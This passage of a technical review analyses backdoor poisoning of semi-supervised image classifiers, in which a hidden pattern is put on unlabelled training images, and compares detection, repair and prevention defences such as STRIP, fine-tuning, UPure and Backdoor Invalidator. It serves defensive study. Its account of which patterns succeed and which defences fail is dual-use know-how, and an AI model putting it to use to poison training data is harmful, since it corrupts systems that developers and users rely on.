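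The choice of ships might explain why Feng and Li's unaltered images had a success rate of only 22.3%, while a patch of the same size reached 94.5% for Connor and Emanuele. It does not explain the low rate for altered images, since moderate alteration worked fairly evenly across classes in Connor and Emanuele's experiments. The number of labels is not a good explanation either, because Connor and Emanuele's attack also worked with 4,000 labels. The remaining possible explanations are the network, the details of the alteration and the training code, and no experiment has separated their effects.

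Feng and Li also found that the most susceptible algorithm differed between datasets. With the plain patch on CIFAR-10, FixMatch had the lowest success rate of the six algorithms they tested and the Π-Model the highest, at 60.4%. On SVHN, FixMatch reached 67.2% while the other five stayed at about 10% or less.

### Patterns on images from many classes

Feng and Li claim more generally that semi-supervised training resists a pattern when it appears on images from different classes. Two existing attacks failed with all three algorithms they tried when the patterned images came from all classes. When they put the patterns only on ships, one attack's success rate rose from 8–9% to 19–30%. They then designed a stronger pattern, whose success rate with FixMatch on CIFAR-10 was 97.1% when only ship images carried it and 8.8% when images from different classes did.

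The 8.8% probably means that the pattern had no effect. Feng and Li compare such figures with the 10% expected from random guessing, but their model was about 94% accurate. If it ignored the pattern, it would classify only about 1% of the images from other classes as ships. The rate would be close to 10% if they also counted real ships, which make up a tenth of the test images. In that case, the 22.3% for the plain patch would be about 14% by the usual measure, which excludes real ships.

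They attribute this to the algorithm working out the correct class of each image. A patterned dog gets the pseudo-label "dog" and a patterned truck gets "truck", so the pattern doesn't predict either class. They also write that augmentation makes the model unlearn the pattern and attend to the content. Their evidence for this is a plot in which patterned images gradually separate into their correct classes during training. The plot shows that the model learns the content, but not that it first learned the pattern and then unlearned it.

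This is compatible with the results for strongly altered images, because in both accounts the pattern needs pseudo-labels concentrated on one class. The attack fails in Feng and Li's experiment because the pseudo-labels are right, and in Connor and Emanuele's because they are wrong, but in both cases they are spread over many classes, so the pattern carries little information about any of them.

It also makes little difference whether a person or the model supplies those labels. In another test, Feng and Li put some of the patterned ships in the labelled set with their correct labels, and the success rate was 96.9%, almost the same as before. Checking the labels would not have helped, because they were already correct.

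These experiments compare patterned images from one class with patterned images from many, but do not test the cases in between. Suppose 80% of the images with a photographer's watermark show horses and the rest show other animals. If the model labels them all correctly, s is 0.8, and the watermark gains weight as long as the mean strong-view probability of "horse" is below 0.8. The model could then learn the watermark as a sign of "horse", though probably a weaker one than if it appeared only on horses.

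## How can a learned pattern be detected, and can the trained model be repaired?

A developer cannot tell from clean accuracy whether a finished classifier has learned a pattern. In the experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the grid never lowered clean accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. Even that loss would be hard to notice, because the developer has no model trained without the patterned images to compare with and few labelled images to test on. With 100 test images and a true accuracy of 90%, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about three points.

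Measuring attack success directly would require the pattern itself, which the developer doesn't know, so detectors have to rely on indirect signs.

### Searching the training images

Activation clustering and the spectral signature method, both from 2018, search for patterned images within each class. They use the activations of a late layer, which are the numbers from which the network computes its class scores. In supervised training with false labels, the images labelled "cat" include real cats and some ships with a grid. The network classifies the real cats as "cat" by their appearance and the ships by the grid, so the activations of the two groups usually differ.

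Activation clustering divides the images of each class into two groups by their activations and treats a small, clearly separate group as suspicious. The spectral method finds the direction v in which the activations of a class vary most. It then gives each image the score

score = ((h − m) · v)²

where h is the image's activations and m is the class average. The developer removes the images with the highest scores.

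Both methods work only if the patterned images stand out from the rest of their class, which is less likely when their labels are correct. The 100 gridded cat images are 2% of the cat class and share most of their features with the other 98%. If the grid shifts their activations by a distance d, it adds 0.02 × 0.98 × d² to the variance in that direction. For this to exceed the largest natural variance among cats, perhaps due to pose, d would have to be about seven times the natural standard deviation. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, also concludes that simple label checks and plain spectral filters fail to catch correctly labelled patterned images.

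Another difficulty, as Connor and Emanuele point out, is that both methods group images by training label, which unlabelled images don't have. The obvious substitute is the class the trained model assigns. This could work because after a successful attack the model assigns nearly all the patterned images to the target class, which puts them in the same group.

However, that group also contains the model's ordinary mistakes. If 5% of the 5,000 images that the model labels as cats actually show other animals, that makes 250 mistakes, more than twice the number of gridded cats. These mistakes may well stand out more than the gridded cats. Connor and Emanuele did not test the substitution, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

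Some newer detectors also need labels. *SCR* (2026) doesn't require the defender to know the pattern, the target class, how many images carry the pattern or whether any do. But it requires a label for every training image and a small set of clean labelled images for reference. A developer using semi-supervised learning has the reference set but lacks labels for the other training images.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* sets aside the images whose loss falls fastest early in training, without grouping them by class, then trains the model to increase its loss on them. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that this did not help in any of four combinations of algorithm and dataset. For FixMatch on CIFAR-10, attack success was 89.3% with the method and 88.1% without it.

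The method failed because, as mentioned earlier, the loss on unlabelled images was almost the same with and without the grid.

### Testing the finished model

STRIP is a detector that checks images while the model is in use, so it needs no labels for the training images. It blends each incoming image with several others and measures how much the model's predictions vary. Blending an ordinary image of a ship with images of a dog, a frog and a truck should give varied predictions. If an image instead carries a grid that the model treats as a sign of "cat", the model should still classify most of the blends as "cat", and STRIP flags the image.

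In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, STRIP identified over 90% of the patterned test images for FixMatch on SVHN. It failed completely for FixMatch and ReMixMatch on CIFAR-10 and for MixMatch on SVHN. They explain that STRIP works only when the model has learned the pattern very thoroughly. Attack success was 97.1% where STRIP worked and between 83.7% and 88.1% in the other three cases.

A gap of about ten points in attack success could accompany such different results because attack success measures the effect of the pattern at full strength, and blending weakens it. In the earlier calculation, a grid with a weight of 5.9 raised the probability of "cat" for a ship from 0.01 to 0.78. At half strength, the same grid would raise it only to 0.16. The model would then label the original photograph "cat" but not the blends, and STRIP would miss the pattern.

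MixMatch and ReMixMatch may have an additional problem because they train on blended images with blended labels. This could teach the model to give mixed predictions for any blend, with or without a pattern.

If STRIP's success depends on the strength of the association, it should work on the FixMatch models that Lee and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, where attack success was 97.5%. They did not include STRIP in their comparison.

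Other methods try to reconstruct the pattern from the model. For each class, they search for one change that makes the model assign almost any image to that class, and they keep the change small by minimising

average loss when the class is the target + λ × size of the change

One way to detect a learned pattern is to search, for each class, for the smallest change to arbitrary photographs that makes the model assign them to that class. This change is normally large. If "cat" needs a much smaller change than the other nine classes, the search has probably found a shortcut, and the change shows roughly what the pattern looks like. The search needs the finished model and some clean images, but no training labels.

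Connor and Emanuele expect methods that examine a finished model to work about equally well after supervised and semi-supervised training, because the attacker wants the same association in both cases. They also think the conspicuous corner marks in their experiments may be fairly easy to reconstruct. None of the three groups tested these expectations. Whether a search can reconstruct the faint grid may depend on how it measures size, since the grid changes each pixel only slightly but covers the whole image.

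### A wrong label without a shared pattern

Unlabelled images can also mislead a model without containing an injected pattern. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) studied attacks that make a model misclassify a single chosen image. For example, an attacker might want the model to classify a particular photograph of a ship as a cat but still classify other ships correctly.

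The attacker adds a chain of unlabelled images that changes gradually from a cat to the chosen ship. The model soon learns to label the first image "cat". The next image looks almost the same, so the model gives it the same label. Once the model is confident enough, it trains on that image as a cat, which makes it more likely to label the following image "cat" too. In one FixMatch run, the model recognised the first image after ten epochs and labelled the chosen ship "cat" at around epoch 80.

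The attack succeeded in 67% of trials when chains made up 0.1% of the unlabelled images, and in 91% when they made up 0.5%. These trials covered three image collections and three algorithms (MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch). Each combination had only eight trials, but Carlini also trained 1,600 FixMatch models on half the data for a quarter of the usual time. The attack succeeded in 51% of those overall, but in about 85% when the wrong label was "bird" or "cat" and 25% when it was "horse".

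More accurate algorithms were more susceptible. The attack rarely succeeded against four older algorithms with at most about 60% accuracy. When Carlini reduced the accuracy of the three newer algorithms to 70–80% by using a smaller network and shorter training, the attack succeeded less often. Adding labels had mixed effects. On CIFAR-10, going from 40 to 4,000 labels reduced the number of successful attacks on MixMatch from five of eight to one of eight, but the number on FixMatch stayed at seven of eight.

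In one variation, the chain started from a cat that was not in the labelled set, and the chosen ship usually ended up with a label that was neither "cat" nor "ship". An image in the middle of the chain had passed the confidence threshold by chance, and its mistaken pseudo-label had spread in both directions.

Carlini's attack depends on wrong pseudo-labels, but the cat photographs with the grid can all have correct ones. The attack also affects only the chosen image, which must be among the unlabelled images, whereas a grid can affect any photograph that someone later adds it to.

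### Watching how predictions change

Carlini's simplest detectors compare pixels. Neighbouring images in a chain are so similar that a standard clustering algorithm puts the whole chain in one large cluster, and removing that cluster stops the attack. Comparing pixels is unlikely to find the cat images with a faint grid, because images of two different cats still have very different pixels even when they share the same grid.

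His main detector compares how the model's predictions change during training. Many other images influence the prediction for an ordinary unlabelled image, but the prediction for an image in the chain depends mostly on its neighbours. After every epoch, the detector records the class probabilities for each unlabelled image. If Δₖ(u) is the change for image u between epochs k and k + 1, the distance between images u and v is

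d(u, v) = Σ ‖Δₖ(u) − Δₖ₊₁(v)‖²

This distance is small when v repeats each change in u one epoch later. Carlini's version also includes a term that compares predictions near the end of training. The detector averages the distance from each image to its five closest matches and flags the images with the lowest averages.

For FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, the average was about 0.02 for ordinary images and 0.00003 for the inserted ones, none of which exceeded 0.0002. A threshold between the two groups separated them perfectly, and Carlini reports the same for every setting he tried. When an attack failed, the detector still found all the inserted images but also flagged 0.1% of the ordinary ones (about 50 in CIFAR-10). The ordinary images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, and removing the false positives did not measurably reduce accuracy.

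The developer then has to train again without the flagged images, which doubles the training time. One FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 took Shejwalkar and colleagues 28 hours.

Carlini excludes shared patterns from his study, and his detector would probably do worse on them. The model recognises a gridded cat by its content, as it does the other 4,900 cats, so its predictions for all of them should change in similar ways. The detector is more likely to work on patterned images that are hard for the model to recognise. In the abrupt change that Connor and Emanuele observed, even images that the model had confidently assigned to other classes moved to the target class. If they all move within one epoch, Carlini's distance could miss the connection because it compares one image's change with another's an epoch later. Comparing changes within the same epoch might work better.

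Connor and Emanuele propose, but did not test, a simpler filter that would drop images whose pseudo-label changes rapidly during training. This might remove the unclear patterned images that strengthen the association, but it would probably miss the clear ones that get the right label early and keep it. The clear images may be enough for the model to learn the pattern, since the attack often worked without any unclear ones. The filter could also remove ordinary images whose labels the model corrects as it improves, such as a dog that it first labelled "cat".

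Even an imperfect filter could help if a person reviews the images it flags. A reviewer who checks images at random will rarely see the grid. If a filter flagged 200 images and 60 of them had the same grid, the reviewer would be much more likely to notice it.

### Repairing a trained model

Some defences work without identifying patterned images. Lee and colleagues' method, UPure, cleans every unlabelled image before training, while Wang and colleagues change the training itself. A developer who already has a trained model can try to repair it.

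Fine-tuning continues training on clean labelled images alone. In the earlier one-unit example, this would not change the grid's weight, because images without the grid have no effect on it. In a real network, the units that respond to the grid also respond to other features, so training on clean images can disrupt the association. A higher learning rate disrupts it more but also damages useful features more.

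Fine-pruning removes units in the last convolutional layer that are inactive on clean images, since these may be the ones that respond to the pattern, and then fine-tunes the rest of the network. The method works best if the network uses separate units for the pattern and the content. In the FixMatch model that Shejwalkar and colleagues trained on SVHN, attack success was still above 80% after they removed 80% of the units.

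Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model, called the teacher, and then trains the original to match the teacher's internal responses to clean images. Its success depends on fine-tuning producing a good teacher. I-BAU, a form of adversarial unlearning, searches for a single small change that causes many errors when added to clean images. It then trains the model to classify the changed images correctly, and repeats both steps. This does not require knowledge of the injected pattern.

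The table shows the results for FixMatch. In each cell, the first figure comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues and the second from Lee and colleagues.

| Repair | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | SVHN, attack success | SVHN, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% / 97.5% | 93.5% / 92.8% | 97.1% / 98.8% | 94.5% / 97.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 81.5% / 3.6% | 92.9% / 92.4% | 95.2% / 2.2% | 93.4% / 96.0% |
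| Fine-pruning | 82.6% / 95.0% | 91.7% / 92.7% | 98.1% / 99.2% | 95.1% / 97.6% |
| NAD | 64.0% / 3.3% | 88.4% / 92.3% | 92.1% / 1.6% | 82.3% / 96.3% |
| I-BAU | – / 97.5% | – / 93.0% | – / 99.1% | – / 97.7% |

In tests by Shejwalkar et al., NAD reduced attack success the most, but on CIFAR-10 the attack still succeeded 64.0% of the time, and accuracy fell by five points. On SVHN, NAD lowered accuracy by twelve points and did little to reduce attack success, which they attribute to poor teacher models.

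Lee and colleagues had far better results with fine-tuning, which left attack success below 9% in all 18 combinations of algorithm and image collection. Accuracy fell by less than two points in every case except UDA on STL-10, where it fell by four.

In Lee's experiments, I-BAU had almost no effect on the grid, but it reduced the success rate of a fainter repeating pattern from 91.2% to 1.2%. This may be because I-BAU searches only small changes, which would let it find something close to the fainter pattern but not the grid. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

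### Why the fine-tuning results differ

The two FixMatch experiments on CIFAR-10 had much in common, including the type of network and the number of labels (100). Lee's grid was more visible, and the model learned it more thoroughly. These differences should make repair harder, if they affect it at all.

The amount of clean data may explain the difference. Shejwalkar and colleagues fine-tuned on the same 100 labelled images they had used for training. Lee and colleagues write in their main text that they used 5% of the labelled data as extra clean data. Five per cent of 100 labels would be five images, too few to cover ten classes, so they more likely meant 5% of the full CIFAR-10 training set. That would be 2,500 images, 25 times as many as the other group used. But their supplement says that they fine-tuned on the labelled training data, in which case both groups used 100 images.

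Lee's other results fit the explanation of a larger clean set somewhat better. On CIFAR-10, attack success after fine-tuning was between 1.8% and 3.6% for all five algorithms, although MixMatch was trained with 4,000 labelled images and the others with 100. The rate was highest on STL-10, at 4.8% on average, although the labelled training sets there had 1,000 to 3,000 images. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images in total, so a 5% clean set would contain 250. This evidence is weak because STL-10 also differs from CIFAR-10 in image size and difficulty.

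The fine-tuning settings may matter just as much. In Lee's experiments, fine-pruning left attack success at 95.0%, compared with 3.6% for fine-tuning alone, even though fine-pruning also ends with fine-tuning. Removing inactive units is unlikely to protect the shortcut, so the fine-tuning step probably differed between the two methods, perhaps in its learning rate, its length or the images it used.

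Shejwalkar and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and tried to keep clean accuracy within 10% of its original value. They found that larger reductions in attack success came with losses of accuracy that made the model unusable. Lee and colleagues lost only 0.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. With so few labelled images, a higher learning rate may damage the model before it removes the shortcut, but neither group varied the number of clean images to test this.

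Fine-tuning can therefore remove the association almost completely, but it may take more clean labelled images than a developer has. Carlini similarly says of his own attack that people who use semi-supervised learning are unlikely to have a large clean labelled set. The developer also could not tell from clean accuracy whether the repair had worked. After fine-tuning, the model that still followed the grid 81.5% of the time had a clean accuracy of 92.9%, while the one that had almost stopped following it had a clean accuracy of 92.4%.

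## Can cleaning the images or changing the training prevent it?

Prevention acts before the model learns the pattern, and it doesn't need the extra clean labelled images that repair may require. A developer can alter every unlabelled image before training so that a pattern loses its effect, or change the training so that the model links the pattern to a class less easily. Both approaches treat all unlabelled images alike, so nobody has to find the ones with the pattern.

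Yan, Wu and colleagues (2021) proposed a defence called Detection-and-Purification, or DePuD, in *Deep Neural Backdoor in Semi-Supervised Learning*. According to Feng and Li, it detects suspicious unlabelled images using heavy regularisation, which limits what a network can fit. Lee and colleagues add that it locates the suspicious region of an image with a heat map of what influenced the model. It then weakens that region's effect with differential privacy, a technique based on random noise.

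Lee and colleagues tested DePuD, which searches for a suspicious region, on the grid. On SVHN, STL-10 and CIFAR-100, it kept attack success below 12% with every algorithm. On CIFAR-10 it worked only for MixMatch, and attack success with the other four algorithms stayed between 86% and 98%. The grid's coverage of the whole image cannot explain this failure, because the grid covered the whole image in the other datasets too. DePuD also greatly reduced clean accuracy, which for FixMatch fell from 92.8% to 85.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.4% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100.

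### Perturbing the fine detail

Lee and colleagues' method, UPure, skips detection. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of fixed wave patterns. Some waves change slowly across the image, and others alternate from one pixel to the next. Each wave has a coefficient, which is its strength in the image. For example, two neighbouring pixels with brightness 110 and 90 have a low-frequency part, their average of 100, and a high-frequency part, the alternation of +10 and −10. A fine grid consists largely of high frequencies, whereas a cat's outline depends mostly on lower ones.

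UPure processes each unlabelled image once, before training:

1. It transforms the image into coefficients. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 of them per colour channel.
2. It changes the coefficients in a square block at the high-frequency end. In the main experiments the block was 16 × 16, a quarter of the coefficients of a small image.
3. It transforms the result back into pixels and masks out a region.

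Lee and colleagues tried three ways of changing the block. In the two-pixel example, setting the alternating part to zero gives 100 and 100. Replacing it with the same part of another image might give 96 and 104, and adding noise might give 113 and 87. The table shows the results for FixMatch on CIFAR-10. The last column is the typical change per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, calculated from the image-quality scores in the paper.

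| Change to the block | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 97.5% | – |
| Set to zero | 90.5% | 0.7% | 5.7 |
| Replace with a labelled image's block | 88.9% | 0.0% | 7.5 |
| Add random noise | 91.1% | 0.0% | 1.4 |

The main experiments used random noise, which reduced attack success to 0.00% for FixMatch on all four image datasets and in every test of UDA and FlexMatch. Attack success also stayed at zero for FixMatch with a second, fainter repeating pattern on CIFAR-10, and close to zero when the share of patterned images varied between 0.15% and 0.5%.

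The exception was ReMixMatch. Attack success against it on CIFAR-10 fell only from 83.7% to 29.6%. The second figure is an average of three runs, so the defence may have failed in one and worked in the other two. Lee and colleagues suspect that distribution alignment interferes with UPure, but they did not test ReMixMatch without the alignment.

### Why the zeros are puzzling

Adding noise worked slightly better than setting the block to zero, which is harder to explain. Setting the block to zero removes part of the grid, while adding noise leaves the grid in place. The noise changes brightness by 1.4 levels, much less than the grid does, so the grid should still be the one thing that all the patterned images share. The mask in the third step can't be the whole explanation, because a smaller block of noise left the pattern effective. Lee and colleagues argue that noise moves a patterned image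 out of the zone where the pattern works, but this describes the result more than it explains it.

The zeros are also lower than the rate a model's ordinary mistakes would normally produce. When Lee and colleagues trained FixMatch with UPure on CIFAR-10 images that contained no pattern, the attack success rate was 0.33%, or about 30 of the 9,000 test images. With patterned images in the training set, it was 0.00%. The model may have learned that the grid means an image does not belong to the target class, which could happen if UPure caused many patterned images to get pseudo-labels for other classes.

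Attack success can't reveal an association of that kind, but another test by Lee and colleagues suggests that the grid still affected some models. They trained models with UPure, then measured accuracy on test images with and without the grid. The two figures were about equal for FixMatch, but UDA's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 77.5% when the grid was present. They report that patterned images tended to be assigned to certain classes, such as birds, ships and airplanes. So a model can have an attack success rate of zero and still be much less reliable on patterned images.

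### What the probability bound assumes

Lee and colleagues support UPure with a lower bound on the probability that a repeating pattern fails. Suppose that n high-frequency coefficients can change, that each changes independently with probability q, and that the pattern fails once at least β of them have changed. Then

P(pattern fails) ≥ Σ C(n, L) qᴸ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᴸ

where the sum runs over L from β to n, and C(n, L) is the number of ways to choose L coefficients out of n. (Their version lets q differ between coefficients.) With 11 coefficients and β = 6, the bound is 0.50 if q is 0.5 and 0.99 if q is 0.8.

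The bound assumes, through β, that changing a certain number of coefficients stops a network from learning the pattern, but the proof would need to establish this. The bound also does not account for the size of the changes, so a tiny change to a coefficient counts as much as removing it completely. UPure adds noise to every coefficient in the block, so q is 1. The bound is then 1 for any pattern that fails after that many changes, and it does not apply to other patterns.

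They also use the theory of lossy compression to argue for a suitable block size. That theory relates the information kept in an image to its visual quality and doesn't cover what a classifier learns from the image. They measured attack success and clean accuracy at several block sizes. Small blocks failed to stop the pattern, and a 24 × 24 block lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. A developer who doesn't know the pattern can measure the loss of accuracy but can't tell whether the block is large enough.

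### The cost in accuracy

For FixMatch, UDA and FlexMatch, UPure never lowered clean accuracy by more than two points in the main experiments, and it raised accuracy in four of the ten combinations. With ReMixMatch, however, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 81.7% on STL-10 and from 72.6% to 61.8% on CIFAR-100.

Those models all trained on data that included patterned images. A developer who uses UPure as a precaution will usually be cleaning images that contain no pattern, and the models may then lose more accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without patterned images, FixMatch with UPure reached 88.0% and ReMixMatch with UPure reached 77.8%. The undefended models in the main experiments reached 92.8% and 87.9%, so the loss would be about five points for FixMatch and ten for ReMixMatch. This comparison is rough, because Lee and colleagues did not report undefended models trained on the same pattern-free images.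 It's also odd that FixMatch with UPure was less accurate without the 100 patterned images (88.0%) than with them (91.1%). Either the settings differed or separate runs vary by several points. If runs vary that much, some of the small losses in the main experiments are uncertain too.

### Blurring, excluding and mixing

Wang and colleagues change the training as well as the images. Their method, Backdoor Invalidator, blurs all the training images, replaces pseudo-labels with complementary labels in the first stage of training, and blends unlabelled images with labelled ones in the second. They report that it reduces average attack success from 84.7% to 1.8%.

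That average evidently covers only the two patterns that work well without a defence, the grid and a fainter repeating pattern. For FixMatch and FlexMatch on the four image collections, the figures for these two patterns average 84% before the defence and 1.6% after it, close to the reported numbers. Including the other three patterns tested, which semi-supervised training already resists, lowers the average before the defence to 38%.

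Wang and colleagues call Backdoor Invalidator the first plug-in method for semi-supervised learning that counters these attacks, meaning one that a developer can add to an existing algorithm. This claim is hard to accept because Lee and colleagues had already released UPure, which works with any of the five algorithms, as a preprint in 2024 and presented it at a computer vision conference in early 2025. DePuD is older still. Wang and colleagues cite the DePuD paper for its description of the attack but don't compare their method with that defence, and they don't mention UPure. Their claim could stand only if "plug-in" excluded methods that clean the images, but the first part of Backdoor Invalidator also cleans them.

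The blur is a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. If a pattern alternately raises and lowers the pixels in a row by 10, and the filter gives a weight of ½ to the pixel and ¼ to each neighbour, the change at a raised pixel becomes ½ × 10 − ¼ × 10 − ¼ × 10 = 0. The same happens at the lowered pixels, so the pattern disappears. The filter barely changes gradual shifts in brightness, but it also blurs fine detail such as fur.

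How much accuracy is lost to blurring depends heavily on the set-up. Wang and colleagues found that the filter alone reduced FixMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 92.6%. When Lee and colleagues tried a Gaussian filter as a comparison for UPure, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 64.8%. They blurred only the unlabelled images, whereas Backdoor Invalidator blurs the labelled ones too. A model that learns its classes from 100 sharp images may label blurred ones poorly. Lee and colleagues also had 100 labels, compared with Wang and colleagues' 4,000, and their filter may have been stronger. On house numbers, which remain readable without fine detail, their accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

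### Learning what an image is not

A complementary label names a class to which an image does not belong. Instead of labelling a photograph "cat", the method might label it "not a ship". Wang and colleagues draw these labels at random from the model's own predictions. Class j becomes a complementary label with probability

(1 − wⱼ) × σ

where wⱼ is the model's probability for class j in the weak view, and σ is the share of unlabelled images for which the weak and strong views currently get the same prediction. Early in training σ is low, so the model gets few such labels. The loss for the label "not j" is

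loss = −log Σ Qᵢⱼ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the model's probability for class i in the strong view. Qᵢⱼ is the probability that an image of class i gets the complementary label j ("not class j"), and the method estimates it during training. The sum converts the model's class probabilities into predicted probabilities for the complementary labels.

In an example with three classes, cat, dog and ship, each image has two correct "not" labels and is equally likely to get either. If the model's probabilities for the strong view are 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 for ship, the predicted probability of the label "not a ship" is ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.45, and the loss is −ln 0.45 = 0.80. Training on this label lowers the score for "ship" and raises the scores for both "cat" and "dog". For "not a dog", the predicted probability is 0.35 and the loss is 1.05.

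If the photograph carries the grid, an ordinary pseudo-label "cat" pushes the grid's weight towards "cat" by 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, as in the earlier calculation. The label "not a dog" pushes it by only 0.26, and "not a ship" by 0.07. Suppose the weak view gives the photograph probabilities of 0.97 for cat, 0.02 for dog and 0.01 for ship, and σ is 0.6. Each of the two correct labels then comes up about 59% of the time, and the mistaken "not a cat" about 2% of the time. The expected push towards "cat" is about 0.18, less than half the pseudo-label's 0.40.

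Wang and colleagues offer a different reason why this should help. They argue that a model can easily learn to link a pattern to one class, but not easily learn that the pattern excludes all the others. The weaker push is a more plausible reason, because the probabilities in a standard classifier sum to 1. A single weight that raises "cat" also lowers every other class, so excluding nine classes takes no more learning than choosing one.

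### What the theorem supports

Wang and colleagues also prove that the complementary loss has the same ideal classifier as the ordinary loss. The proof assumes that minimising the ordinary loss gives the true class probabilities, and that the matrix Q is invertible, so the class probabilities can be calculated from the "not" probabilities. In the three-class example, an image with true probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 has "not" probabilities of 0.10, 0.425 and 0.475. Doubling each of these and subtracting the result from 1 recovers the true probabilities.

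This is a reason to expect good accuracy, but not resistance to the pattern. If the ideal classifiers under both losses are the same and one follows the grid, so does the other. The theorem doesn't show whether they follow the grid because, like the one by Wei and colleagues, it concerns only images like those in training, which include no gridded ships. A second theorem bounds how far a classifier trained on limited data falls short of the ideal, again on average over images like those in training. Any resistance must therefore come from how training proceeds before it reaches the ideal, or from the blur and the mixing.

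### What each part contributes

The mixing blends each unlabelled image that has a confident pseudo-label with a labelled image, which always makes up at least half of the blend. If a gridded cat contributes 30% and a labelled horse 70%, the target is 0.7 horse and 0.3 cat. Wang and colleagues conclude that the grid becomes more strongly associated with the mixed class than with the target class, which is true of a single blend but not of the whole set. The labelled images come from all ten classes, so over many blends the average target is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 for "cat" and 0.07 for each other class. The grid therefore still predicts "cat" better than any other class. With 100 classes the averages are about 0.31 and 0.007, so the imbalance is greater and the mixing should work less well on CIFAR-100, which is what they found.

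The table shows results for FixMatch with the grid when the parts are used separately and together. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

| Parts used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% / 93.8% | 71.1% / 91.8% |
| Blur | 92.6% / 8.9% | 59.4% / 11.2% |
| Complementary labels | 86.4% / 1.2% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Mixing | 93.9% / 26.7% | 70.4% / 53.8% |
| Blur and mixing | 93.1% / 5.7% | 65.9% / 12.4% |
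| Blur and complementary labels | 84.1% / 0.4% | 51.3% / 0.3% |
| All three | 93.4% / 2.5% | 65.4% / 3.2% |

Complementary labels reduced attack success more than either of the other parts, but they also reduced accuracy the most. Under the theorem, the ideal classifier is the same, but the trained model was eight points less accurate than ordinary FixMatch on CIFAR-10 and 18 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to complementary learning needing more training steps. If so, the model may have been both less accurate and more resistant to the grid because it had learned less from the unlabelled images in general. Longer training with complementary labels would test this, since attack success should then rise with accuracy, but they don't report such a test.

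In the full method, this matters less because the ordinary pseudo-labels return in the second stage. Comparing "all three" with "blur and mixing" gives a fairer estimate of the complementary stage's effect. Adding that stage reduced attack success from 5.7% to 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.4% to 3.2% on CIFAR-100, with almost no change in accuracy. This fits the earlier evidence that a model that has already learned the content well learns the pattern less readily.

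### Does Backdoor Invalidator keep accuracy?

According to the paper's abstract, the method doesn't reduce accuracy on clean data, but the results are mixed. With the grid in the training data, FlexMatch gained ten points of accuracy on SVHN and five on STL-10. On CIFAR-100, FixMatch and FlexMatch lost about six points and MixMatch almost eight. UPure did better there. With FixMatch, it reached 71.0% accuracy and no attacks succeeded, compared with 65.4% accuracy and a 3.2% attack success rate for Backdoor Invalidator. Both groups used 2,500 labels, but they trained their models separately and neither tested the other's method.

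The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 also depended on which pattern was in the data. FixMatch with Backdoor Invalidator scored 65.4% when the training set contained the grid but 70.6% when it contained small squares. There were so few patterned images that they should hardly affect clean accuracy, so the defence's settings may have differed. Wang and colleagues state that they used the same blur radius throughout, but they also say a smaller radius is enough for the fainter pattern and recommend a stronger defence for stronger attacks. A developer who doesn't know whether there is a pattern can't adjust the defence to it.

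Accuracy falls further when labels are scarce. With the grid on CIFAR-10, it was 93.4% with 400 labels per class, 86.4% with 25 and 78.1% with four. Sohn and colleagues reached about 95% with 25 labels per class in ordinary FixMatch training, though their settings differed. Attack success stayed below 4% at every number of labels, but accuracy fell most when there were few labels, which is when semi-supervised learning is most useful.

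The protection weakened when more images carried the grid. Attack success was 7.6% when half of one CIFAR-10 class was patterned and 21.3% when a whole CIFAR-100 class was patterned. A reviewer would notice that many patterned images more easily.

### Patterns outside the assumption

UPure and the blur both rely on the assumption that the pattern consists mainly of rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. UPure's noise leaves the other three quarters of the coefficients unchanged, and blurring preserves slow changes. Wang and colleagues base this assumption on Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that a pattern must repeat across the whole image to work, but the larger corner marks in Connor and Emanuele's experiments worked without repeating.

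Neither group tested its defence on an effective pattern that doesn't repeat over the image. Lee and colleagues used only two patterns, both repeating. Wang and colleagues tried five attacks, three of them non-repeating, and Backdoor Invalidator kept the success of all three at 3.4% or less with FixMatch and FlexMatch. However, these three never exceeded 36% without a defence and were often near zero, so there was little to prevent. Wang and colleagues argue that a defence against attacks designed for semi-supervised learning will also handle conventional ones, but the corner marks show that an attack's success doesn't depend only on how specialised its pattern is.

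Complementary labels and mixing don't depend on frequency, so Backdoor Invalidator has a better chance than UPure of working on other patterns. The results with complementary labels alone, without blur, support this to some extent. But those results come from the grid, and complementary labels might work differently on a pattern that the model learns at a different point in training.

Some newer work on self-supervised encoders, which learn to represent images without labels, assumes less about the pattern. *DEFUSE* (2026) considers a defender who suspects an encoder but doesn't know its training data or the attack. The method uses public image generators to reconstruct an image from the encoder's output, then checks whether the reconstruction shows the same thing as the original. If the encoder's output for a gridded ship is similar to its output for a cat, the reconstruction should no longer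 show a ship. The method can catch patterned images when someone uses the encoder, but it doesn't stop the encoder from learning the pattern.

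## Why is semi-supervised training also used as a defence?

In most of the experiments so far, the model learned the pattern because it labelled the patterned images itself. Yet several defences for fully labelled data delete labels and have the model assign new ones. These defences are for developers who get labelled images from an outside source, where someone may have added a pattern to some images and changed their labels.

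In these defences, the developer splits the collection into images with trustworthy labels and images with suspect ones, deletes the suspect labels, and trains on both parts with a semi-supervised algorithm such as MixMatch. The model can still learn what animals look like from the suspect images, but the deleted labels no longer influence it.

### Two patterned images

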